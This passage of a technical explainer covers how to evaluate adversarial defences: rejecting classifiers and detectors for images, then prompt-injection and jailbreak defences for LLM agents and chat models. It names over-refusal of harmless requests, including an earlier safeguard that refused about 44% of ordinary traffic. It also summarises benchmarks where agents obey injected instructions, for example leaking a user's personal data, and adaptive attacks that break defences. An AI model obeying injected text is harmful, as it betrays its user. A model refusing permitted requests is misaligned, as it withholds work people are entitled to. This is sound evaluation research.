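Doubling the budget on SVHN lowered the score by only 1.8 points under the developers' attack, but by 36.2 points under the other. The flat result could easily pass for a strength of the defence, since CCAT's training is meant to make it reject large changes. (The stronger attack also uses more computation, because it repeats the search for every wrong label and three step sizes.)

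When a defence can reject, the evaluator should check accepted wrong labels separately from rejections. Suppose an attack gives these invented results:

| Budget | Wrong label accepted | Rejected | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 18% | 12% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| 16/255 | 22% | 63% | 15% |

The share of correct labels falls steadily, as it should. But the share of accepted wrong labels drops from 31% to 22%, which is impossible for a perfect attack. The attack probably uses its whole budget and pushes many pictures past the region where the defence accepts a wrong label into one where it rejects them. Under the free rule, the defence would appear to get safer as the attacker gets stronger. The evaluator can carry over the successes from 8/255, which raises the 22% to at least 31%, but also needs a better attack. A fall in rejections can be genuine, though, because a stronger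 attack may turn rejections into accepted wrong labels.

With a large enough budget, any working attack should succeed on every picture. Zimmermann and colleagues mention failure with unlimited changes as a sign of a seriously flawed evaluation, a check that Carlini and colleagues had described earlier. If the attacker may change each colour value by the full 255 steps, they can turn a picture of a frog into any other picture, including a clean photograph of a truck that the defence accepts and labels "truck". The success rate should therefore reach 100% even if rejections don't count against the defence, provided that for every true label there is a picture that the defence accepts and labels as something else. If the attacker's goal is to cause a rejection, a single picture that the defence rejects is enough to reach 100%, since every input can be changed into it.

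Evaluators sometimes stop at a budget of 128/255, where an attacker can already turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier that can't reject gives all of these pictures the same label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%. A defence that can reject may refuse the grey picture, and its score could legitimately stay high if rejections aren't penalised, so the evaluator has to test it over the full range of budgets.

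If an attack fails at the full range, the evaluator can restart it from a clean picture of another class that the defence accepts. If this succeeds but starting from the frog fails, the search from the frog is probably getting stuck, perhaps in a region where the defence rejects everything and the gradient gives no useful direction.

### A test with a known answer

An attack can pass the budget checks and still miss most of the adversarial examples at 8/255. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a stricter test. They alter the defence so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the normal budget, then check whether the attack finds it.

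For each test picture, they draw random pictures well inside the ε-ball and at least one exactly on its edge. They replace the classifier's last layer with a new one that has two outputs, one for the clean picture and the inner pictures and the other for the pictures on the edge, and train only that layer. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every picture on the edge is an adversarial example for the clean picture. Otherwise, they skip that test picture.

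They then run the original attack on the altered classifier. The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and they set the pass mark at 0.95. As a control, they try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random changes do almost as well as the attack, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks have since broken all 13 defences. One failed evaluation scored 0.04 because a programming mistake let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

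The evaluator also has to choose how hard the test is. Adding more inner pictures or moving the new decision boundary closer to the edge of the ball makes it harder. For one defence, Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks that left it with robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they made the test harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell, while the strongest still found every adversarial example. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random changes succeed much less often.

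A pass doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. One of the two faulty evaluations that passed used the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so on pictures that were already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this, because the altered classifier is always right on the clean picture. In the other evaluation, random changes succeeded on more than 75% of pictures, so the test was too easy.

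### Testing attacks on detectors

For a defence with a detector, a planted example is useful only if the detector accepts it. In their "regular test", Zimmermann and colleagues therefore resample the images on the edge until the detector accepts them. The attack must then find an input that changes the new label and gets past the detector.

An attack that targets only the classifier could still pass the regular test, because the developers tuned the detector for the original task and it may reject very little in the altered one. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, with planted examples that the detector rejects. To pass it, an attack must both change the label and cause a rejection, which an attack that targets only the classifier is unlikely to do reliably. They require an attack to pass both tests. The attack behind the detector's claimed 99% scored 0.26 on the regular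 test and 0.63 on the inverted one, and their replacement scored 0.99.

An inner search only has to find a rejection, while the inverted test also requires a change of label, so the inverted test doesn't quite test the inner search. An evaluator can check the search without altering the defence. Random changes within the budget will cause some pictures to be rejected, and the search should find a rejection for each of those pictures too. The check is easy to pass, so an inner search that fails it is clearly too weak to support a claim that the defence rarely rejects.

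If the defence rejects inputs according to the classifier's confidence, replacing the last layer changes the confidence values and therefore which inputs the defence rejects. The evaluator then has to confirm that the altered defence accepts the planted example.

Dummy classes cause a similar problem. The test removes the last layer, which contains DUCAT's dummy outputs. If an ordinary two-output layer replaces it, AutoAttack might well pass the test, even though it overstates DUCAT's robustness by 29 points. Zimmermann and colleagues advise developers of unusual defences to build their own version of the test and to keep the original way of producing labels. For DUCAT, that would mean giving each of the two new outputs a dummy partner and counting the attack as successful only if it changes the final label, which the defence produces by converting dummy outputs back into real ones.

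## Checking a detector's published numbers

A reviewer often has only the rates in a paper, with no log and no defence to attack. Most detector papers give the classifier's clean error, the false-positive rate (the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects) and the false-negative rate (the share of attacked inputs that it fails to reject). Tramèr adds the three to get a bound on the robust error with detection, which forgives the rejection of an attacked input but not of a clean one:

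$$R^{\text{rej}}_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}+R_{\text{clean}}$$

A defence fails on a sample if its classifier mislabels the clean input, if it rejects the clean input, or if it accepts an attacked version and mislabels it. The share of samples with at least one of these failures can't exceed the sum of the shares for each type of failure.

Tramèr works through the results for a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, it rejected at most 20% of clean images and missed at most 19% of attacked ones, and its classifier had a clean error of 5%. These rates add up to a robust error with detection of at most 44%, so the 2021 paper in effect claims a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. The attack budget was 4.0 in ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images treated as points in space.

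The sum is pessimistic because it counts some samples more than once. The log of 1,000 images shows by how much:

| Failure | Images |
|---|---|
| Classifier's label wrong when clean | 120 |
| Rejected when clean | 50 |
| Wrong label accepted after attack | 245 |
| Sum of the three | 415 |
| Images with at least one failure | 350 |

Of the 65 extra failures, 20 come from clean images that the classifier mislabelled and the defence rejected, and 45 come from images that failed both before and after the attack. The lower bound on robust accuracy with detection is therefore 58.5%, while the true figure is 65.0%. The overlap could be larger for the detector from Raghuram and colleagues. If its rates were exactly 20%, 19% and 5%, its robust accuracy with detection could be from 56% to 80%. This gap doesn't matter when a reviewer is checking whether a claim is too good to be true, because the bound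 is the lowest robust accuracy consistent with the claim.

The false-positive and false-negative rates must come from the same threshold. The clean error must be the classifier's error with the detector switched off, since otherwise the sum counts every rejected clean image twice. Papers differ on whether the false-negative rate covers all attacked inputs or only those that fooled the classifier, but the bound holds either way.

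The 56% figure holds only for the attacks in the paper, and a stronger attack could reduce it considerably. The reviewer still has to decide whether to believe the paper's claim, because this calculation only establishes what the claim is.

### Papers that give only an ROC area

Tramèr could not turn one summary figure, the area under the ROC curve, into a useful bound. An area of 0.95 gives very little information about performance at any particular threshold. The detector might miss every attacked input until it rejects 5% of clean ones, and then catch every attacked input. Or it might catch about 96% of attacked inputs while rejecting only 1% of clean ones.

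The area does limit the errors at the best threshold. If the detection rate never exceeds the false-positive rate by more than $J$, the area can't exceed $1-(1-J)^2/2$. So for an area $A$, there is some threshold at which

$$\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}\le\sqrt{2(1-A)}$$

If a detector's area under the ROC curve is 0.95, its false positive rate and miss rate add up to at most about 32% at some threshold. With a clean error of 5%, the reviewer could conclude that robust accuracy with detection is at least 63% at that threshold. But the paper wouldn't show which threshold that is, and using it might mean rejecting almost a third of clean inputs. The defence may well use a different one.

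### Turning a detector into a classifier

It is hard to judge whether 56% is plausible, because detectors have no long-standing baseline like adversarial training. Tramèr addresses this with a theorem that converts a claim about a detector into one about an ordinary classifier. If a detector achieves a certain robust accuracy with detection at budget ε, one can build a classifier that never rejects inputs and has at least that robust accuracy at ε/2. The classifier's clean accuracy is also at least as high as the detector's.

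The new classifier labels an input as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and output the label of that one.
3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a picture $x$ of a frog. This means that it labels $x$ "frog", and that it either answers "frog" or rejects for every input within ε of $x$. An attacker changes the picture by at most ε/2 to get $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, it must label it "frog", because $\hat x$ is within ε of $x$.

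If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search is certain to find something, since $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search might find a different input $x'$ first. But by the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third:

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

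So $x'$ is also within ε of the frog, and since the detector accepts it, the label must be "frog". The new classifier is therefore right on every input within ε/2 of $x$. This applies to every picture on which the detector is robust, so the classifier is robust on at least as many pictures. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

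Nobody could run this classifier exactly. For a detector with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the search covers a ball of radius 4/255, which contains up to about 10²⁹³¹ images.

A classifier this slow is still informative, because it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that researchers don't know how to get more robustness from computation alone. He cites a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more data however much computation is available. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so a lack of computation doesn't seem to limit its robustness on new images. If this is right, a reviewer should find a claimed 90% at 8/255 for a detector as surprising as a claimed 90% at 4/255 for a plain classifier.

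The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Other researchers have proved that robust classification requires a great deal of computation for some artificial data. Tramèr considers such data unnatural, and points out that human vision apparently handles small changes to photographs without impossible amounts of computation.

### What the reverse direction loses

Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier with a certain robust accuracy at ε/2 can be turned into a detector with at least the same robust accuracy with detection at ε. The detector runs the classifier on the input, then searches for a point within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input.

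Suppose this detector accepted an attacked frog $\hat x$ as a truck. Then the classifier would label everything within ε/2 of $\hat x$ "truck", including the point halfway between $\hat x$ and the clean picture. That point is also within ε/2 of the clean picture, so the classifier wasn't robust on this frog in the first place. (Tramèr states the result for any distance, but the proof needs a halfway point. The usual distances between pictures provide one, at least if colour values can be fractions.)

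Turning a classifier into a detector this way lowers its clean accuracy. The detector rejects every clean picture that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. Turned into a detector for 16/255, the best classifier on RobustBench would keep its 73.71% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy would fall from 93.68% to 73.71%. CPR, the defence from Chen and colleagues, uses the same idea with an approximate search and a much smaller radius, so it rejects far fewer clean pictures.

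### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For each, he calculated the claimed robust accuracy with detection, using the sum of the three rates where necessary, and compared it with the best robust classifier he knew of at half the budget. The table gives the eight claims about CIFAR-10:

| Distance | Detector's budget | Claimed, with detection | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
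|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| ℓ2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

The claim at a perturbation size of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, compared with 30% for the best classifier in 2021. Of the 14 detectors, 12 have claims that imply a more robust classifier than the best one known at the time. The exceptions are the detector at 8/255 in the table and an ImageNet detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 30%, compared with 55% for the best classifier. None of the 14 papers mentions that its results would be a breakthrough in classification.

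The most extreme case is the MNIST result from Raghuram and colleagues. Their ℓ2 budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8, which the detector should accept and label "8". A robust accuracy of 74% is hardly possible under those conditions.

The comparison figures date from 2021, and classifiers have improved since. We can update some of the verdicts using the best classifier's current accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. The claims at 20/255 and 26/255 imply classifiers with about 80% accuracy at 10/255 and 13/255. Classifiers that robust would score at least as well at 8/255, so both claims still exceed the best known result. This comparison favours the detectors, because the best classifier trained on 300 million additional images. The 96% claim at 4/255 also looks too high,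 because the same classifier doesn't reach 96% even on clean images.

The two exceptions can't become suspicious as classifiers improve. The other verdicts, including all those for ℓ2 distance, are based on the 2021 figures and are less certain. Three detectors were ahead by only 2 to 7 points, and better classifiers may well have overtaken them. If so, the count of 12 would fall. Gaps such as 75% against 30% seem less likely to have closed.

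When a detector's published numbers overstate its robustness, the usual cause is that it was tested against weak attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten detectors and found that many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Tramèr reports that later attacks also completely broke many of the detectors he surveyed.

### Certified detectors

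Certified defences come with a proof of robustness, so a weak attack can't inflate their scores. Tramèr compared a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021 with a certified classifier from 2020, both on CIFAR-10:

| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The results are almost equal, as the theorem would suggest if neither side had an advantage. Tramèr concludes that, with current techniques, a robust detector can handle about twice the budget that a robust classifier can. The comparison covers one detector and one classifier at two budgets, so it is fairly weak evidence for a general rule.

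The theorem is also less useful for checking certified claims. With unlimited computation, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every image in the ball, so it would not be very surprising if a certified detector implied a slow but much better certified classifier. The certified detector is still more practical because it runs efficiently, unlike the classifier in Tramèr's proof.

### Attack success multiplied by the miss rate

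Some papers combine the classifier's and detector's results in one number by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of successful attacks that the detector misses. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, call this the overall attack success rate. Their defence adds a second network to the classifier. This network is meant to steer attacks towards inputs that a detector can easily recognise.

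They argue that the product is fairer than the detection rate alone, and one of their results on MNIST supports this. An attack that adds the same perturbation to every digit fooled their classifier on just 0.3% of digits. The detector caught only 66.7% of these, but 0.1% of all the attacks both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

The product can replace the false-negative rate in Tramèr's sum, and usually gives a tighter bound. By itself, however, it leaves out rejected clean inputs. Zhang and his co-authors report results on CIFAR-10 at two thresholds, for a classifier with a clean error of 10.0%. The last column adds the clean error and the false-positive rate to the product:

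| Attack | False-positive rate | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 5% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Momentum attack | 5% | 8.3% | 23.3% |
| Momentum attack | 0.5% | 13.7% | 24.2% |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the momentum attack reuses gradients from its earlier steps. When clean rejections are counted, the threshold that rejects 5% of clean images is clearly worse under DeepFool and less than a point better under the momentum attack. The product alone makes this threshold seem better under both attacks, and much better under the momentum attack.

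Lorenz and colleagues use the same product to criticise RobustBench. They argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes pictures so much that a simple detector can catch nearly all of them. For one of their detectors, which looks for unusual patterns in a picture's frequencies, the product is 0% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

The paper does not report false-positive rates, but it does give the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the F1 score of 79.8% for the shrunken ImageNet implies that the detector flagged about 34% of clean images. The classifier also mislabels 34% of clean images. Adding the 11% of attacks that the detector missed gives a total of 79%, so robust accuracy with detection is only guaranteed to be at least 21%. A reader who saw only the 11% would probably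 expect a much higher accuracy.

The same calculation suggests that the detector differed between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the F1 scores imply that it flagged about 8% of clean images in the AutoAttack test and about 42% in the DeepFool test, where it also missed 53% of the attacks. A single detector with a fixed threshold would flag about the same share of clean images in both tests. Lorenz and colleagues probably trained a separate detector for each attack, but a defender can't know in advance which attack a deployed detector will face.

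None of the attacks tested is designed to evade the detector. Even so, the product on the shrunken ImageNet rises from 11% at 8/255 to 49% at 1/255, and an attacker with the larger budget can always make the smaller change. The results are good evidence that AutoAttack is the wrong test for a system with a detector, but they do not show that the system is safe from an attacker who knows about the detector.

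Another detector in the same paper examines the classifier's internal activations, and Tramèr's theorem shows why its score is weak evidence of worst-case robustness. The detector missed only 0.3% of AutoAttack's images on the shrunken ImageNet and, by the same calculation, flagged about 0.3% of clean ones. Taken as worst-case results, these figures would mean a robust accuracy with detection of at least 65% at 8/255, which by the theorem would imply a classifier with 65% robust accuracy at 4/255. The ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's survey reached only 55% at a quarter of that budget, on full-size images. Lorenz and colleagues don't make a worst-case claim, but a reader could easily take their figures that way.

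Zhang and his co-authors tested some attackers who could see the output of the defence's second stage, and DeepFool's success rate rose only from 1.9% to 3.3%. However, they acknowledge that an attacker who could inspect the combined network could separate the original classifier from it and break the defence. They propose disguising the join between the two networks, but neither success rate covers attackers who exploit that join.

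### How far the comparison can be trusted

An implausible claim is a reason to examine the evaluation more closely, but the claim might still be true. The detector might be a breakthrough, or somebody might find a way to turn extra computation into robustness. Tramèr suggests that authors who believe their numbers should also claim the breakthrough in classification that follows from them, and expect the scrutiny that claim would get. A reviewer's obvious next step is to ask for a strong adaptive attack.

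A detector's published accuracy can be plausible and still be wrong. CPR with TRADES has a robust accuracy with detection of 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which implies a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. Plain classifiers had reached 79% by 2021, so 57.1% is plausible, but a better attack could still lower it.

The theorem also doesn't cover fast classifiers. A fast, robust detector might exist for a task where every robust classifier is too slow to use, and Tramèr thinks it implausible that his method could convert detectors into classifiers efficiently. Working on detectors may therefore make sense for someone who needs a practical defence, even if detection and classification are equally hard in terms of data.

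The proof needs a true distance, one that obeys the triangle inequality, and the size of an adversarial patch isn't one. In a patch attack, the attacker may change the pixels in one small area however they like, as with a sticker, and evaluators measure the attack by the size of that area. A sticker in the top left corner and another in the bottom right are each small, but a single patch covering both would cover most of the picture. Two changes within half the budget can therefore add up to one far outside the full budget. This means a reviewer can't use the proof to check a patch detector's claims against those of patch classifiers.

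Correct answers on attacked inputs also don't guarantee that a defender can detect the attack when a task has more than one right answer. In classification, a defender that labels attacked inputs correctly can detect the attacks by checking whether its label differs from the model's. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), which studies attackers and defenders with limited computation, proves that for some generative tasks a defender can answer most attacked inputs correctly and still be unable to detect the attack. When two different answers can both be right, a disagreement between the defender and the model doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

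## Refusals and failed tasks in language models and agents

A language model writes text instead of picking a label, but like a classifier, it can decline to answer. If a user asks a chat model how to kill a frozen computer program, the model may refuse because the wording sounds violent. Evaluators call refusing a harmless request over-refusal, and it corresponds to rejecting a clean input. Most attacks on chat models are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful help that the model would normally refuse.

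An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as an email account or a banking system, to carry out tasks. It reads emails and web pages that other people wrote, and an attacker can place instructions in them, which is called a prompt injection.

| Image classifier | Chat model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, clean input | Useful answer to a harmless request | Completes the task without an attack |
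| Wrong label, clean input | Poor answer to a harmless request | Fails at the task without an attack |
| Rejected clean input | Refuses a harmless request | Halts without an attack |
| Right label, attacked input | Refuses a harmful request | Completes the task and ignores the attacker |
| Rejected attacked input | Also a refusal, and also correct | Halts |
| Wrong label, attacked input | Gives harmful help | Obeys the attacker, or fails at the task |

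A task that the agent can't complete even without an attack is a clean-incorrect sample. The agent may also fail to carry out the attacker's instruction because it isn't capable enough, which is easy to mistake for resistance.

### One hundred tasks and two defences

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks when nobody attacks it. An evaluator then adds an attacker's instruction to the data for every task and tests two defences. One filters out suspicious text and continues the task, and the other stops the task if it finds any.

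| Result under attack | Filter | Halting defence |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed, attack failed | 45 | 20 |
| Attacker's goal reached | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 45 | 80 |

The attack success rate is 10% for the filter and 0% for the halting defence. An agent that was switched off would also score 0%, so the lower rate does not by itself make the halting defence better. Utility under attack, the share of tasks completed despite the attack, is 45% for the filter and 20% for the halting defence.

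Many of the failures are unrelated to the attack, because the agent couldn't do 40 of the tasks even without it. If every completed task is among the other 60, the filter preserves 75% of what the agent can do and the halting defence 33%.

The halting defence could still be better if a successful attack is harmful enough. Let an uncompleted task count as a loss of 1 and a successful attack as a further loss of $k$. The filter's total loss is then $55+10k$ and the halting defence's is 80, so halting is better when $k$ is above 2.5. But most tasks probably don't contain an attack. Suppose only one in 100 does, and the halting defence also stops 15 of the 60 tasks the agent could complete without an attack, while the filter stops none. Halting is then better only when $k$ is above about 151. An attack might well be that harmful if it empties a bank account, but not if it posts a silly message.

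### Outputs that make no sense

Weak agents often produce outputs that an evaluator can't classify as either obeying or resisting the attacker. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases that combine 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. It treats outputs as invalid if they break the required format, repeat the previous step or have no real content. The paper reports the attack success rate over all outputs and over valid outputs only. The first rate is roughly the second multiplied by the share of valid outputs.

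| Agent | Valid outputs, no attack | Valid outputs, attacked | Attack success, all outputs | Attack success, valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98.8% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 82.4% | 24.1% | 21.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama2-70B | 82.4% | 45.1% | 39.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama2-13B | 100% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 50.0% |

Qwen-7B obeyed the attacker in 87.4% of its valid outputs, though it looks slightly safer than GPT-4 when all outputs are counted. Zhan and colleagues use the rate over valid outputs as their main result, arguing that invalid outputs reflect a lack of ability.

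That is reasonable for Qwen-7B, but leaving out invalid outputs can hide damage from the attack. Llama2-13B gave valid outputs in all 51 tests without an attack, but in only about 18 of the 1,054 tests with one. Its 50.0% rate over valid outputs is based on those 18. In the other cases the agent was useless to its user, perhaps because the injected text disrupted it. These cases count as failed attacks in the rate over all outputs and are left out of the rate over valid outputs. An evaluator should report the share of valid outputs with and without the attack alongside either rate.

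*InjecAgent* also doesn't measure whether the agent finishes the user's task. Each test starts after the agent has fetched the data and covers only its next one or two actions, so the benchmark can't show how much useful work a defence prevents.

### Three figures for every agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark that does measure this. It has 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking systems. Combining each task with the attacker goals for its system gives 629 test cases. For every agent they report:

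- benign utility, the share of user tasks completed without an attack
- utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- targeted attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Their results for five models of the time show why all three are necessary:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
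|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 0.95% |

Command-R+ has the lowest attack success rate, but it completes only a quarter of its tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tend to be easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's goal even when they try to pursue it. Claude 3 Opus is an exception. It is nearly as capable as GPT-4o, but its attack success rate is less than a quarter of GPT-4o's.

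The untargeted attack success rate is sometimes calculated as 100% minus utility under attack. For Command-R+ this gives 74.9%, but the model fails at 74.6% of the tasks without any attack, so the attack itself seems to have had almost no effect.

GPT-3.5 Turbo appears to do slightly better when attacked, but the difference is within the margin of error. Agents can also succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so the evaluator should repeat the clean runs, as with randomised image defences, and require success both with and without the attack.

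The margins of error may also be too small. GPT-4o's benign utility has a published margin of 3.6 points, which is right for 629 independent tests, but the benchmark has only 97 user tasks, which would give a margin of about 9 points. The calculation apparently counts each task once for every attacker goal paired with it. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence on the same benchmark, also keeps these pairs when it removes the attack, so the same user task may run several times. Each task then has the same weight with the attack as without it, but repeated runs of one task aren't independent evidence. A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks would avoid the problem.

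### A real defence that halts

One of the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on GPT-4o closely resembles the invented halting defence. It runs a detector on everything the tools return and stops the agent if the detector flags anything. Another, the tool filter, makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, then removes the other tools.

| Defence | Utility under attack | Attack success |
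|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 47.7% |
| Detector that stops the agent | 21.1% | 8% |
| Tool filter | 56.3% | 7.5% |

The detector and the tool filter have almost the same attack success rate. But under attack, the agent completes more than twice as many tasks with the filter as with the detector, and slightly more than with no defence. The detector also raises many false alarms and greatly reduces benign utility. The tool filter's weakness is that in 17% of cases, the tools for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack.

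A defence can also help an agent complete more tasks when it is not under attack. When Debenedetti and colleagues repeated the user's instructions after every tool result, GPT-4o's benign utility rose from 69.0% to 85.5%.

They also tried four wordings of the attack on the undefended agent and counted a case as a successful attack if any of them worked. This raised the attack success rate by about 10 points, to 57.6%, and lowered utility under attack from 50.1% to 31.6%. Part of the fall in utility may be due to chance, because the agent had four opportunities to fail at each task. None of the four wordings was an adaptive attack, so the scores for the defences are probably too favourable.

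### Resistance or inability

An attack can fail because its instructions are incomplete. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write attacker instructions, and about 30% lacked a detail that the tool required, such as the currency for a sale. The agent would have had to ask for the detail, and the evaluator would have recorded a failed attack. The researchers rewrote these instructions by hand.

The same problem affected *Render Before Reading*. No attack succeeded with the benchmark's default instructions to the agent, but the agent's records often showed it postponing payments because details were missing. A second set of instructions encourages the agent to act on its own. This reduces the postponements, so a 0% attack success rate with these instructions would be more convincing.

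Some agents start on the attacker's goal but don't finish it. In *AgentDojo*, one goal requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and send out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one but never both, so the attack success rate for this goal is 0%. *Render Before Reading* therefore reports a strict rate for completed goals and a relaxed one that also counts attempts. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) uses a similar pair of rates from the WASP benchmark, one for agents diverted at any point and one for agents that complete the attacker's task. The relaxed rate better indicates what a more capable agent might do.

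An evaluator can check whether an agent is able to carry out the attacker's goal by giving it that goal as an ordinary request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that *AgentDojo* includes this test. If the agent in the invented case could achieve only 40 of the 100 attacker goals on request, the 10 successful attacks would be 25% of the goals it was able to achieve.

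Apparent attack successes can also be false. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) notes that a model may pick the attacker's tool without having seen any attacker instruction. *InjecAgent* gives each agent only the tools for the user's request and the attacker's goal, so a confused agent has few other tools to pick. The 2024 study added two more tools to make such accidents less likely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a more serious fault in another benchmark, which added the attacker's tool to the agent's plan whether or not the agent had chosen it. The attack success rate was 100% even where the agent would have ignored the attacker, and it dropped once the agent could choose freely. Running each test without the injected instruction would show how often the agent reaches the attacker's goal anyway.

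### Defences that cost ordinary work

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that earlier evaluations measured usefulness badly. Two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions in its data. Their developers had compared both the defended and the undefended models with an older model, and found that all beat it about equally often. But two models can beat a weak opponent equally often and still differ in quality. Jia and colleagues instead scored the models on seven language tasks with known answers, such as spam detection and summarising:

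| Version of Llama-3-8B | Score without attack | Attack success value, standard attack | Attack success value, adaptive automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Under the standard attack, both defences look excellent. The other two columns show that they also make the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, and that a stronger attack defeats StruQ completely. (The automated attack is slow to run, so the last column is based on only 50 cases.)

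The attack success value is the model's average score on the attacker's task, so a hijacked model must also do that task correctly to score well. On a second test, which uses multiple-choice questions, the undefended Llama model answers 45% of questions correctly when a user asks them, and its attack success value is 0.46. GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, answers 73% correctly and has an attack success value of 0.75, so Llama looks safer only because it answers fewer questions correctly.

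Wrong answers can also match the attacker's by chance. The SecAlign model gets 66% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions wrong. If the answers are single letters from A to D and its errors are spread evenly, about 22% of its answers would match the attacker's without any attack. Its measured value of 0.14 is below that, so it is weak evidence that the attack ever worked.

Jia and colleagues report detectors' false-positive and false-negative rates alongside the area under the ROC curve. PromptGuard has an area of 0.92 on the seven tasks and catches every attacked input, but it flags 89% of the clean ones. With an area of 0.92, there must be a threshold at which the two error rates add up to at most 40%, so the threshold in use was very poor. Attention Tracker has an area of 1.00 on the multiple-choice questions but misses 69% of attacks there. An adaptive attack raised Attention Tracker's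 miss rate to 100% on those questions and to as much as 96% on the seven tasks, where it had previously missed none.

### Blocked jailbreaks and refused conversations

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built for its chat models. Separate classifiers check the user's request and the model's answer, and block content that could help someone make weapons such as toxic chemicals. On jailbreak types that were not in the classifiers' training data, the guarded model blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on chemists and students.

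The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier version of the system, which people were paid to try to break. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Quoting its resistance to people together with the later version's 0.38 points would wrongly suggest that a single tested version achieved both.

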